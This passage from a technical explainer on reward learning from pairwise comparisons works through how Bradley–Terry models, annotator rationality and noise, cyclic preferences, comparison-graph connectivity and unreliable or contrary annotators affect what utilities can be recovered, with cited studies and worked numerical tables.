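Skalse and colleagues also proved that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than either does alone if each can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. But they suggest collecting data in several environments instead, because most sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment.

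### Why mistakes carry information

According to the table, an annotator who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. A perfect annotator prefers A to B every time, whether A is slightly better or far better, so the comparisons reveal only the order of the options (ordinal information). An annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model makes fewer mistakes as the gap between options grows, so the error rate also reveals the relative size of the gaps (cardinal information).

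A ranking may not be enough to choose between options when chance is involved. Suppose an analyst knows only that the annotator ranks A above B and B above C, and has to decide whether the annotator would be better off with B for certain or with an even gamble between A and C. Utilities of 2, 1.9 and 0 for A, B and C fit the ranking, and so do 2, 0.1 and 0. The gamble has an expected utility of 1 in both cases, so B is the better choice under the first set of utilities and the worse choice under the second.

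When β is known, the annotator's error rates determine how B compares with an even gamble between A and C. With β = 1, preferring A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time gives utilities of 2, 1 and 0, so B is exactly as good as the gamble. Another annotator with the same β and the same ranking might also prefer A to C 88% of the time, but prefer A to B only 62% of the time and B to C 82% of the time. The log-odds for those last two comparisons are about 0.5 and 1.5, so B has a utility of about 1.5, well above the gamble's 1.

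This is why noiseless comparisons are the exception to the rule that most data are good enough for finding the best policy. A machine may have to choose between an action that leads to B and one that leads to A or C by chance, and a ranking of the outcomes doesn't determine which action is better. Noiseless comparisons of clips sometimes contain cardinal information, because a clip's return is the sum of its rewards. If doing one thing twice ties with doing another once, the tie fixes the ratio of their rewards. But in a task where the first step has a positive reward and all later steps have a reward of 0, any positive value for that first reward produces the same ranking.

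Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the all-or-nothing test of Skalse and colleagues shows whether some compatible reward leads to a different result, but not how much is at stake. They propose measuring each possible decision by its worst case across the compatible rewards, then choosing the decision whose worst case is least bad. If A is worth 1, C is worth 0, and the analyst knows only the ranking, B could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1, and choosing either B or the gamble risks a loss of nearly 0.5. If the data place B between 0.45 and 0.6, choosing B risks a loss of only 0.05. The data fail the all-or-nothing test in both cases, even though the possible loss from choosing B is small in the second.

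To infer the gap in value between two options from error rates, an analyst needs to know more than that the annotator makes mistakes. An annotator who presses the wrong button 10% of the time will choose the better option in 90% of comparisons whether the gap is tiny or enormous, so their errors give no information about its size. Now suppose that A and B are long technical answers. The annotator may confuse them because they are hard to read, not because they are close in value, in which case the analyst will underestimate the gap. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. It also depends on the same utilities determining both the annotator's errors and how they value gambles, which error rates alone can't confirm.

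Recovering a person's ranking of options requires much weaker assumptions than recovering the gaps in value between them. The economists Chambers, Echenique and Lambert proved in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) that an analyst can recover the ranking without knowing how the chance of error varies from pair to pair, as long as the person chooses the better option more than half the time. The analyst picks, from a suitable class of possible preferences, the one that disagrees with the fewest answers, and this estimate converges to the truth as the answers accumulate. No similar method recovers the gaps, because the same error rates imply different gaps under different noise models.

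The gap is also hard to measure in practice when the annotator is very rational, because errors are so rare. With β = 10 and a gap of 1, the annotator errs about once in 22,000 answers, so 10,000 answers will more likely than not contain no errors. The analyst can then conclude that the gap is large, but cannot tell a gap of 1 from a gap of 2. Unlimited data would identify the gap for any finite β, but a dataset of realistic size stops providing useful cardinal information long before the annotator becomes perfect.

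Lotteries avoid this difficulty because they don't rely on errors. If a perfect annotator is indifferent between B and an even gamble between A and C, then B's value is halfway between the values of A and C. Comparisons like this, which Amin and Singh's procedure also uses, fix every ratio between gaps in value but leave the unit of measurement arbitrary.

### Fitting the model to data that do not obey it

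The discussion so far has assumed that the annotator follows the model exactly. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the data rather than from an assumed model, and ask what a fitted Bradley–Terry model represents if the annotator does not follow it.

Each record in their data consists of a prompt x, a chosen response and a rejected one. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability of a record in which y is chosen over y′. The *conditional preference distribution* is

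ω(y preferred to y′, given x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

This is the share of comparisons between y and y′ that y wins. It is defined whatever process produced the answers, and unlimited data would determine it for every pair that people compare. Analysts introduce utilities only to explain these shares.

A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly if and only if each response y has a positive number h(x, y) such that the odds of y over y′ equal h(x, y) / h(x, y′) for every pair compared. The score for y is then the logarithm of h(x, y). The odds around any loop of comparisons must therefore multiply to 1, which is equivalent to the rule that the log-odds must add up.

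Pukdee and colleagues also found that data always pass this test when the chosen responses are drawn from one pool and the rejected responses are drawn independently from another. A Bradley–Terry model then fits, and each response's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the chosen pool to its frequency in the rejected pool. If a response makes up 30% of the chosen pool and 10% of the rejected pool, its score is ln 3, or about 1.1.

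Given this result, we should be cautious about treating a good fit as evidence that the scores reflect anyone's values. If a developer filled one pool with the output of a strong language model and the other with the output of a weak one, the Bradley–Terry model would fit perfectly even though no annotator had compared anything. The scores would describe the two language models. Pukdee and colleagues also warn that the Bradley–Terry model may fit badly if someone creates the chosen response by editing the rejected one, because the two responses are then far from independent.

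### A preference that runs in a circle

If the test fails, the usual training method still produces a score for every response. Pukdee and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, it finds the scores that minimise

the sum over pairs of (share of comparisons devoted to the pair) × KL(ω, σ),

where ω is the actual rate at which one response beats the other and σ is the rate that the scores predict. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions, which is zero only if they are the same. In geometric terms, the fitted model is the projection of the data onto the set of Bradley–Terry models, the nearest point that the set contains. But "nearest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

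Suppose an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 73% of the time. The odds around this cycle multiply to about 20 instead of 1, so no scores reproduce these rates. The annotator might be judging each pair by whichever quality differs most, such as accuracy, clarity or tone. Pooling the answers of people with different rankings can also create a cycle.

If the analyst asks about all three pairs equally often, the data are symmetric, so the three scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. An annotator with strong and stable preferences then gets the same scores as one who answers at random. If 80% of the questions are about one pair and 10% are about each of the other two, the best-fitting scores are no longer equal. The lowest score in each row of the following table is set to 0.

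| Pair with 80% of the questions | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, all pairs equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | A, C, B |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | B, A, C |
| C and A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | C, B, A |

The annotator's preferences are the same in every row, but each option ranks first in one row and last in another. When most questions are about A and B, the model predicts that A beats B 69% of the time, which is close to the truth, but that B beats C only 40% of the time, when the actual rate is 73%. The fitted "utilities" depend partly on which questions the analyst asked, and asking more questions in the same proportions will not change them.

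Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the general pattern in a simulation with 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, without changing the best-fitting scores. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted rates fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, while for the unaltered preferences it fell from 6.9 to 2.8. So scores that stabilize as data accumulate are not evidence that the model is right.

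### Which comparisons to collect

Even if the model is right, some sets of comparisons are much more useful than others. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this difference to two quantities. One is the *margin*, the gap between the true scores of two responses. The model ranks the two correctly as long as its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the margin.

The other is *connectivity*. We can draw a graph with a point for each response and a line between any two that annotators compare, thicker for more frequent comparisons. If they compare only A with B and C with D, the graph has two separate pieces. Adding 100 to the scores of A and B then changes no prediction about the pairs compared, so even unlimited data can't determine whether A is better than C. A single thin line between the pieces solves this in principle, but the estimate of the gap between A and C will be poor until annotators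 have made that rare comparison many times. For a finite list of responses, Pukdee and colleagues measure connectivity by the Fiedler value, a standard quantity from graph theory that is zero when the graph is in separate pieces and grows as the links between them get stronger. Their bound on the error in the estimated gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity.

They also measured both quantities in four public datasets of compared responses. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each, then tested all four models on comparisons from UltraFeedback, one of the datasets.

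| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, and their low connectivity to a test of general instructions may explain why they did worse than SHP despite larger margins. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of data. The test's correct answers also came from another reward model rather than from people, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model.

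### Large samples that still mislead

Connectivity concerns options that annotators have had some chance to compare. Often there are far too many options to compare, and the analyst has to extend the preference to options that nobody has seen. In an earlier paper, *Preference Identification* (2017), Chambers and colleagues showed that this extension can go badly wrong even if the person choosing never makes a mistake.

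Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the person always prefers the larger number. The analyst asks about pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. After any finite number of questions, one fraction, say 0.001, is the smallest that has come up. Suppose a utility starts at 2 for the number 0, drops to 0 at 0.001, and then climbs steadily to 1 at the number 1. It is continuous and fits every answer so far, but it ranks 0 above 1. More questions can narrow the range that could contain such a spike near 0, but continuity rules the spike out only if the analyst has the answers for all the fractions.

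The preference is therefore identified in the sense of Koopmans's thought experiment, but an analyst who collects more and more answers may never get close to it. Chambers and colleagues proved the stronger result that, whatever the person's preference, the analyst can fit a continuous preference to all the answers at every stage and still have the fitted preferences converge to complete indifference. Near any two options, the fitted preference eventually ranks some nearby pairs one way and some the other.

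The remedy is to restrict the preferences under consideration. If the options are amounts of goods and the person always prefers more, each answer also reveals how they would choose between many other pairs. Someone who chooses basket A over basket B would also choose any basket fuller than A over any basket emptier than B. Chambers and colleagues proved that, with this restriction, all preferences that fit the answers converge to the true one as the number of answers grows.

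Utilities need additional care because dividing them by the number of questions a person has answered doesn't change any choice, but makes them shrink towards zero, which represents indifference, as that number grows. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) showed in *Recovering Utility* that utilities can fail to converge to the right answer even when, in theory, only one utility function of the required form represents the preference. They also showed that for choices between uncertain sums of money, a preference for more money is enough to prevent this failure in many standard models.

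Such a restriction is easy to defend for money, but Chambers and colleagues note that it would be unreasonable for choices between different kinds of object, as when families choose schools, because everyone would have to agree on a ranking in advance. Language model responses are more like schools than sums of money. A reward model has to score a practically unlimited number of them from a finite set of comparisons, and its scores for unfamiliar responses depend on the assumptions built into the network as well as on the annotators' answers.

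## What is lost when the annotator's rationality is unknown

An analyst who doesn't know β cannot divide the log-odds by it, and so can learn only the product of β and each gap in utility. For the annotator who prefers A to B and B to C 73% of the time, and A to C 88% of the time, the products are 1, 1 and 2. Many combinations of values and rationality give these products, and some of them rank the options in the opposite order.

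### Four explanations of the same answers

The argument about planners and rewards carries over to comparisons almost unchanged, because a comparison is a task with a single step. The situation is the pair shown, and the possible actions are choosing one option or the other. The policy is a table of how often the annotator chooses each option in each pair, and the planner is whatever turns the annotator's utilities into that table. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote their proof for people who always do the same thing in the same situation, but a planner can also return a table of probabilities. So for any table and any utilities, some planner turns those utilities into that table.

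The planner in that proof does not use the utilities at all. Less extreme planners also imply different values for the annotator, and all four explanations below produce the same three percentages.

| Explanation | Utilities of A, B, C | How the annotator answers | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preferences, fairly careful answers | 2, 1, 0 | β = 1 | A |
| Stronger preferences, more careless answers | 4, 2, 0 | β = 0.5 | A |
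| Opposite preferences, reversed answers | −2, −1, 0 | β = −1 | C |
| No preferences | None | Fixed habits | None |

For A over B, the first three rows give 1 × (2 − 1), 0.5 × (4 − 2) and −1 × (−2 + 1), which all equal 1. For A over C, they all give 2. More generally, multiplying every utility by any nonzero number and dividing β by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. The answers rule out only β = 0, which would mean random choice.

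A negative β describes someone who tends to choose what they like less. Jeon and colleagues call the extreme case, a person who always picks the worst option, "anti-rational". *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which estimates the reliability of online workers, also allows negative values, with β running from −1 for an "adversarial" worker through 0 for a "spammer" to 1 for a perfect annotator.

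The annotator in the last row might choose the shorter response most of the time without caring which response is better. If A is shorter than B and B is shorter than C, this habit could produce the same percentages as a preference for A.

### The wrong scale and the wrong sign

Confusing the first two rows does little harm when the analyst is serving only this annotator. In both, A has the highest utility, C has the lowest, and B is exactly halfway between them, so a machine maximising either set of utilities would make the same choices, even between gambles.

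The scale matters when the analyst adds up the utilities of different people. Suppose a second annotator prefers C to A 73% of the time. If both annotators have β = 1, the first gains 2 from getting A instead of C and the second loses 1, so A has the higher total. But if the first has β = 4 and the second has β = 0.5, the first gains 0.5 and the second loses 2, so C has the higher total. The answers fit both cases, because a strong preference and a careful annotator both produce lopsided percentages.

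Analysts often fix the scale by convention, as *Finding the Signal in the Spam* does, and this is still necessary with more flexible models of noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own average reward and its own standard deviation for the noise, but doubling all the averages and standard deviations doesn't change any prediction.

Getting the sign of the utilities wrong is much worse than getting their scale wrong. A machine that maximises utilities of −2, −1 and 0 for options A, B and C would choose C, which is the worst option for an annotator whose true utilities are 2, 1 and 0. No convention about units can fix this, because the two sets of utilities rank the options in opposite order.

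Having several annotators does not settle the sign either. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) developed a method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* that learns one shared reward and a β for each annotator, which can be negative. Reversing the reward and every β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons alone cannot show which version is correct. Their method starts by trusting all annotators equally, which lets the majority decide. In simulations, it found the correct reward in all 200 runs when three annotators were reliable and one answered in reverse, but found the opposite reward every time when one was reliable and three answered in reverse.

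The inferred ranking can be the reverse of the true one even when the annotator isn't perverse. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as β times the utility gap plus a "default", which covers influences such as the order or format of the responses. Suppose the annotator's true utilities for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, with β = 1, and a habit of choosing concise responses adds 4 to A's score, 2 to B's and nothing to C's. The scores are then 4, 3 and 2, so the log-odds are again 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. The Bradley–Terry model fits these answers perfectly but ranks C, the annotator's favourite, last.

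### Restricting what utility can depend on

Requiring utility to depend only on the options, and not on the act of answering, rules out some of the strange explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann allow it to depend on both, so an annotator who always clicks on the left-hand response could value clicking on the left. The greedy explanation, which rewards whatever the person does, requires utility to depend on the act of answering.

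Preference learning usually gives each option a single utility that doesn't depend on the other option or on where the two appear on the screen. If an annotator always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, no such utilities can make all three choices correct, though a reward assigned to answers rather than options can. Under the same restriction, if the annotator in the running example has stable preferences and A is worth more than B, the 27% of answers in favour of B must be mistakes.

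The restriction doesn't exclude the reversed explanation. If utilities of 2, 1 and 0 depend only on the options, so do utilities of −2, −1 and 0. The restriction also allows an annotator with no preferences, since a utility of 0 for every option doesn't depend on the act of answering.

### What consistency can show

Checking whether an annotator's answers are consistent might reveal a perverse annotator. The usual checks are versions of transitivity, which He and Natenzon (2023) illustrate with an example in *Moderate Utility*. If someone chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, weak transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least 50% of the time, moderate transitivity more than 60%, and strong transitivity at least 80%. The Bradley–Terry model implies strong transitivity and also requires the log-odds of choosing A over C to equal the sum of the log-odds for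 the other two pairs.

The annotator in the running example passes all these tests. But the tests use only the table of percentages, and the explanations with β = 1 and β = −1 produce the same table. The analyst therefore can't distinguish the two explanations by testing the table, no matter how many answers they collect.

A perfectly perverse annotator is as consistent as a perfectly rational one with the same values. If the rational annotator always ranks A above B and B above C, the perverse one always ranks C above B and B above A. Reversing every answer in a transitive table gives another transitive table, under any of the three versions of transitivity.

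Measures of rationality based on consistency have the same limitation. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) classifies everyone who follows the Bradley–Terry model as "maximally rational" in pairwise choices. That includes an annotator who answers in reverse, because the model fits their answers with reversed utilities, and one who answers at random, because the model fits those answers with equal utilities.

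Inconsistency can still be a useful warning that an annotator has no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets of human feedback. This changed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. However, a filter like this would keep an annotator who always chose the shorter response, since that habit is perfectly consistent.

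### Pairs that are hard to judge

So far, each annotator has had the same β for every question, but some pairs are harder to compare than others. In an example attributed to the statistician L. J. Savage and retold by He and Natenzon, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell, and the child still can't decide between it and the pony. But the child immediately chooses it over the first bicycle.

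The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this child's choices. If the bicycle and the pony have equal utility, the model implies that the child chooses the bicycle with the bell over the pony as often as over the plain bicycle.

In 1969, Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo found the same pattern in a task with correct answers. They showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asked which had the larger area. The inmates detected a given difference in area 85% of the time when the rectangles had similar shapes, but only 67% of the time when the shapes were less alike. An analyst who assumed a single β would infer that the difference was about two and a half times as large in the first case as in the second.

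Economists and psychologists model this with *moderate utility*, in which

P(a preferred to b) = F((u(a) − u(b)) / d(a, b)).

Here F is an increasing function that turns the strength of a preference into a probability, and d(a, b) is how hard it is to compare the two options. If F is logistic, 1/d(a, b) acts as a separate β for each pair. The difficulties must behave like distances, so the difficulty of comparing A with C cannot exceed the difficulty of comparing A with B plus that of comparing B with C. He and Natenzon proved that the model can reproduce a table of choice probabilities if and only if the table is moderately transitive.

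A 73% preference may now reflect a gap of 1 that is easy to judge or a gap of 5 that is five times as hard to judge. When F is logistic, all of the following combinations fit the running example.

| Utilities of A, B, C | Difficulty of A–B | Difficulty of B–C | Difficulty of A–C | B or an even gamble between A and C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Equally good |
| 2, 1.5, 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | B |
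| 2, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | The gamble |

With A at 2 and C at 0, the rule about distances keeps B between 0.5 and 1.5. If the analyst doesn't know the shape of F either, B could be almost anywhere between A and C. Annotators' mistakes therefore seemed to provide cardinal information only because the analyst assumed that all pairs are equally hard to judge.

The order of the options can still be recovered, as He and Natenzon prove for moderate utility in general. Some information about how hard the options are to compare can be recovered too. If someone chooses A over B more often than A over C, even though they prefer B to C, then A and C must be harder to compare than A and B. But these results require F to be increasing, which means that people choose what they prefer more often than not. This assumption, rather than the data, rules out the reversed explanation.

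Xing's model drops the rule about distances. If there are no defaults, any utilities in the right order fit the answers, so A, B and C could be worth 100, 99 and 0. If each pair can also have its own default, utilities in any order fit, so the ranking is lost too.

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". In a hidden case, annotators might split evenly between two fluent medical answers because most of them overlook a dangerous dose in one. Finding such a difference by collecting more labels takes many of them. Even if the analyst knows the annotators' rationality, β, identifying the better answer with an error rate of at most 5% takes at least 3.24 / (β × gap)² labels, where the gap is the difference in value between the two answers. With a gap of 1, that is at least 324 labels at β = 0.1 and 32,400 at β = 0.01.

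When some comparisons are harder than others, a fitted model can rank two options in the wrong order even if most answers to every question are correct. Xing gives an example in which A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the annotator easily sees that B is better than C and chooses it 88% of the time, but A's advantages are hard to notice, so the annotator chooses A over each of the others only 60% of the time. If the analyst asks about all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives B a score of about 1.1 and A a score of about 1.0. These percentages violate strong transitivity, so a test for it would at least show that the model is wrong.

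Such violations are common. Female túngara frogs choose mates by their calls, and in one experiment they chose call B over call A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in only 69%. The reviews that He and Natenzon cite find that people often violate strong transitivity but rarely violate moderate transitivity.

Difficulty is not the only possible cause of these violations when the data come from many people. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, discusses an experiment in which people chose KitKats over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKats over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Perhaps KitKats and fruit snacks are hard to compare. But the percentages also fit a population in which nobody ever makes a mistake:

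| Ranking, from best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Si found that differences between people explained the results of this experiment, and of another on image similarity, better than differences in difficulty did. Choice data can sometimes rule out one of these explanations. If people choose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, differences in taste alone cannot explain their choices.

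The same problem affects the evidence from language models. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the responses of different models, and kept 15,001 votes after removing ties and pairs of models with few votes. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would be expected to produce 2.5%. The excess is statistically significant but small, and Xing notes that pooling different people and prompts could also have caused it.

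Allowing for difficulty also makes answers harder to predict. If someone chooses A over B 95% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, moderate transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least 95% of the time, while weak transitivity would allow 51%. He and Natenzon consider moderate transitivity a good compromise between flexibility and predictive power. But *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that neither moderate nor weak transitivity is enough by itself to estimate the choice probabilities meaningfully. An analyst who wants to allow for difficulty therefore has to assume something about which pairs are difficult, or measure their difficulty, for instance with response times.

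### Comparisons as answers to a question

The reversed explanation requires an annotator who reliably says the opposite of what they think. One can reasonably object that this is very unlikely, and that an analyst has better reasons to dismiss it when working from comparisons than from ordinary behaviour.

Part of the reason is that comparisons involve much less planning. A poor chess player makes moves that lose the game, and an analyst who assumed optimal play might conclude that the player wanted to lose. The same player can say "win" when asked whether they would rather win or lose. Someone comparing two paragraphs doesn't need to foresee an opponent's moves or their own future lapses of willpower. The researcher also chooses both options.

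The annotator is answering a question, and we usually treat people's answers as testimony, assuming that they are honest and know roughly what they are talking about. This is a much weaker assumption than optimal behaviour because it allows frequent mistakes. If the annotator chooses the better option in each pair more than half the time, we could recover the ranking from unlimited answers.

An analyst can use the framework of Jeon and colleagues to check how much of this advantage is real. The framework treats all human feedback as an approximately rational choice. To interpret the feedback, the analyst specifies the options the person had and what each option means for the robot's behaviour. Switching a robot off, for example, is a choice between letting it continue and having it stay where it is. An instruction is a choice among all the things the person could have said. "Do not go into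 the water" is compatible with the robot never moving, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so. The analyst knows both the options and their meaning for comparisons, but has to guess at one or both for most kinds of feedback.

That supports the first part of the objection, but β multiplies the reward in the formula for every kind of feedback. Reversing the signs of the reward and every β therefore leaves the probability of every demonstration, correction, instruction and comparison unchanged. If the analyst knows nothing about β, even the instruction "Avoid the rug" could come from an anti-rational speaker who wants the robot on the rug. More kinds of feedback cannot settle the sign of the reward as long as the analyst treats each as a choice with an unknown β.

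In this framework, assuming that annotators are honest and have basic competence means assuming that β is positive. This assumption is modest, but it is normative because the answers cannot confirm it. An analyst could support it by asking annotators to compare a clear response with gibberish. An annotator who chose the clear response would probably not be answering in reverse. That inference still relies on a belief from outside the data, that people prefer clear responses to gibberish, though few would dispute it.

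Assuming that β is positive doesn't determine its size or show which pairs are difficult. Overestimating β can be harmful, as Jeon and colleagues found in a simulation where a person could either correct a robot or switch it off. Treating the choice between the two as deliberate helped the robot learn more about the reward when the choice really was deliberate, but made it perform much worse when the person chose at random. If the person was at least moderately deliberate, misjudging the exact degree mattered much less.

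Even honest answers can mislead an analyst about what the annotator is judging. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers an annotator who compares two partial routes for a robot and may prefer the one that would be faster for a perfect driver, even though the trained robot would go wrong on it. A study with human participants confirmed that beliefs about the robot's abilities affected preferences. Comparing short clips therefore doesn't entirely remove planning, because annotators may still think about what happens next.

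It may also be unclear whose values the answers express. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between annotators who extend the designers' judgement, those who provide independent evidence about some fact, and those whose judgements carry authority in themselves. An annotator who follows a company's guidelines may be honest, competent and consistent while choosing responses they personally dislike. The utilities that best explain those answers describe what the annotator thinks the company wants.

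## Learning rationality by comparing annotators

One annotator's comparisons identify only the annotator's rationality, β, multiplied by the gaps in utility between options. If a second annotator has the same values but a different β, dividing the first annotator's products by the second's cancels the utility gaps and leaves the ratio of their βs.

Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, use this idea to learn utilities and rationality together. They assume that all annotators share one set of utilities, and they give each annotator k a separate rationality parameter:

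log-odds of a over b for annotator k = β_k(u(a) − u(b)).

Their algorithm estimates the shared utilities and all the βs jointly from everyone's answers.

Suppose we add a second annotator to the running example, and this annotator prefers A to B 62% of the time, B to C 62% of the time and A to C 73% of the time.

| Comparison | Log-odds, first annotator | Log-odds, second annotator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
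| A over B | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A over C | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If the two annotators have the same utilities, the first annotator's β is twice the second's. The βs could be 1 and 0.5, or 10 and 5, because multiplying every β by ten and dividing every utility by ten changes none of the percentages. Comparisons therefore identify the ratios between the βs but not their absolute sizes.

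The analyst can still use the ratios to decide how heavily to weigh each person's answers. When two options are close in value, the statistical information in one answer about the gap between them is proportional to β², so the analyst needs four answers from the second annotator to learn as much as from one answer by the first.

Treating everyone as equally rational can even put the options in the wrong order. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to everyone. A careless annotator with β = 0.25 compares A with C and prefers A 62% of the time, while a careful one with β = 1 compares B with C and prefers B 73% of the time. An analyst who assumes equal βs will conclude that B is better than A. The mistake does less damage if both annotators answer the same questions equally often. Pooling the two annotators in the table gives rates of 68% for A over B, 68% for B over C and 81% for A over C,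 and the fitted utilities are still in the right order, with B halfway between A and C.

Estimating the βs would correct the first case only if the two annotators' questions overlapped. If one annotator compared only A with C and the other compared only B with C, any ratio of βs would fit their answers. Yamagata and colleagues tested their method with trainers who advised an agent on its actions. The agent used the learned utilities as its rewards and performed better when the method accounted for differences in rationality.

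They say that the method needs no calibration data or further assumptions once the utilities are shared, but shared utilities are a strong assumption. The second annotator might be just as careful as the first but care half as much, with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and β = 1. This would produce the same answers, and the difference matters whenever the analyst adds up different people's utilities.

Comparisons can at least show that annotators have different values. If the second annotator's log-odds had been 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the ratios would have been 2, 1 and 1.3, and no single β could have explained the difference. The test becomes strict with more people and options. Ten annotators who each follow the Bradley–Terry model on 100 options together have 990 independent gaps in log-odds, and the shared-utility model must fit all of them with 108 free parameters. Passing such a test is good evidence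 that the annotators' utilities are proportional, but it doesn't show whether they are equal.

### Unreliable and contrary annotators

Crowdsourcing websites pay strangers small sums to answer questions. Some of these workers answer at random to finish quickly, and a few misread the instructions and answer backwards. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adapted the Bradley–Terry model to detect both. Their version, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator a reliability η, the probability of agreeing with the true preference. If p is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that a is better than b, then

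P(annotator chooses a over b) = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p).

An annotator with η = 1 follows the ordinary model. At η = 0.5 the formula gives 50% for every pair, so the answers have no effect on the fitted scores. At η = 0 it gives 1 − p, and the method in effect reverses the answers before using them. Unlike β, η also limits how often someone can be right about an easy question, since the probability never rises above η for an annotator who is usually right. Christiano and colleagues built a 10% chance of a random answer into their model, which amounts to η = 0.95 for everyone.

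As with β, the predictions stay the same if we negate every score and replace every η with 1 − η. Each p becomes 1 − p, so the formula becomes (1 − η)(1 − p) + ηp, which equals the original.

Chen and colleagues resolve this by starting the calculation with η = 1 for everyone. They fit the scores, re-estimate each annotator's reliability, and alternate between the two steps until the estimates settle. Starting this way means assuming that most annotators are honest. Alternatively, they ask each annotator five questions with known answers and start from how many the annotator gets right.

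They compared the two approaches in a simulation with 100 annotators and 100 items. Ten annotators judged each of 400 pairs. The figures below are the percentage of all item pairs that each approach ranked correctly.

| Average reliability of annotators | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, trusting everyone at first | Crowd-BT, five known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
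| 0.83 | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

When most annotators were contrary, trusting everyone at first produced a ranking that was almost exactly backwards. At an average reliability of 0.33 it did worse than the ordinary model, because it found the pattern in the answers more accurately and then read it the wrong way round. Five known answers per person were enough to fix this. (The good result at 0.50 probably owes something to luck, since an evenly divided crowd gives no hint about which direction is right. The ordinary model's 54.2% suggests that this particular crowd leaned slightly towards honesty.)

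Chen and colleagues also suggest that an analyst without an expert could treat a pair as known if more than ten people have judged it and at least 90% of them agree. This rule would help find careless annotators, but it can't determine the direction, because if most annotators were contrary, they would agree on the wrong answers.

In a test with real annotators, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. They made 12,728 comparisons, about 20 each, using passages from 491 documents with known reading levels. The ordinary model ranked 68.2% of pairs correctly and Crowd-BT 69.8%. A rival model with a separate noise level for each annotator, which is close to giving each one a β, reached 68.6%. The gains are small, perhaps because most of the annotators were good. Crowd-BT estimated that about half were perfect.

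### Annotators with different values

Reading difficulty has a right answer, so it makes sense to treat disagreement about it as error. But people who disagree about which chatbot response is better may want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when an analyst pools such answers and fits one set of utilities. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the reward model's input, including the annotator's identity, their instructions and the causes of their random errors.

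In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, and asks its users which responses they find helpful. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority benefits slightly, but poorer students lose information that might have determined whether they could afford college.

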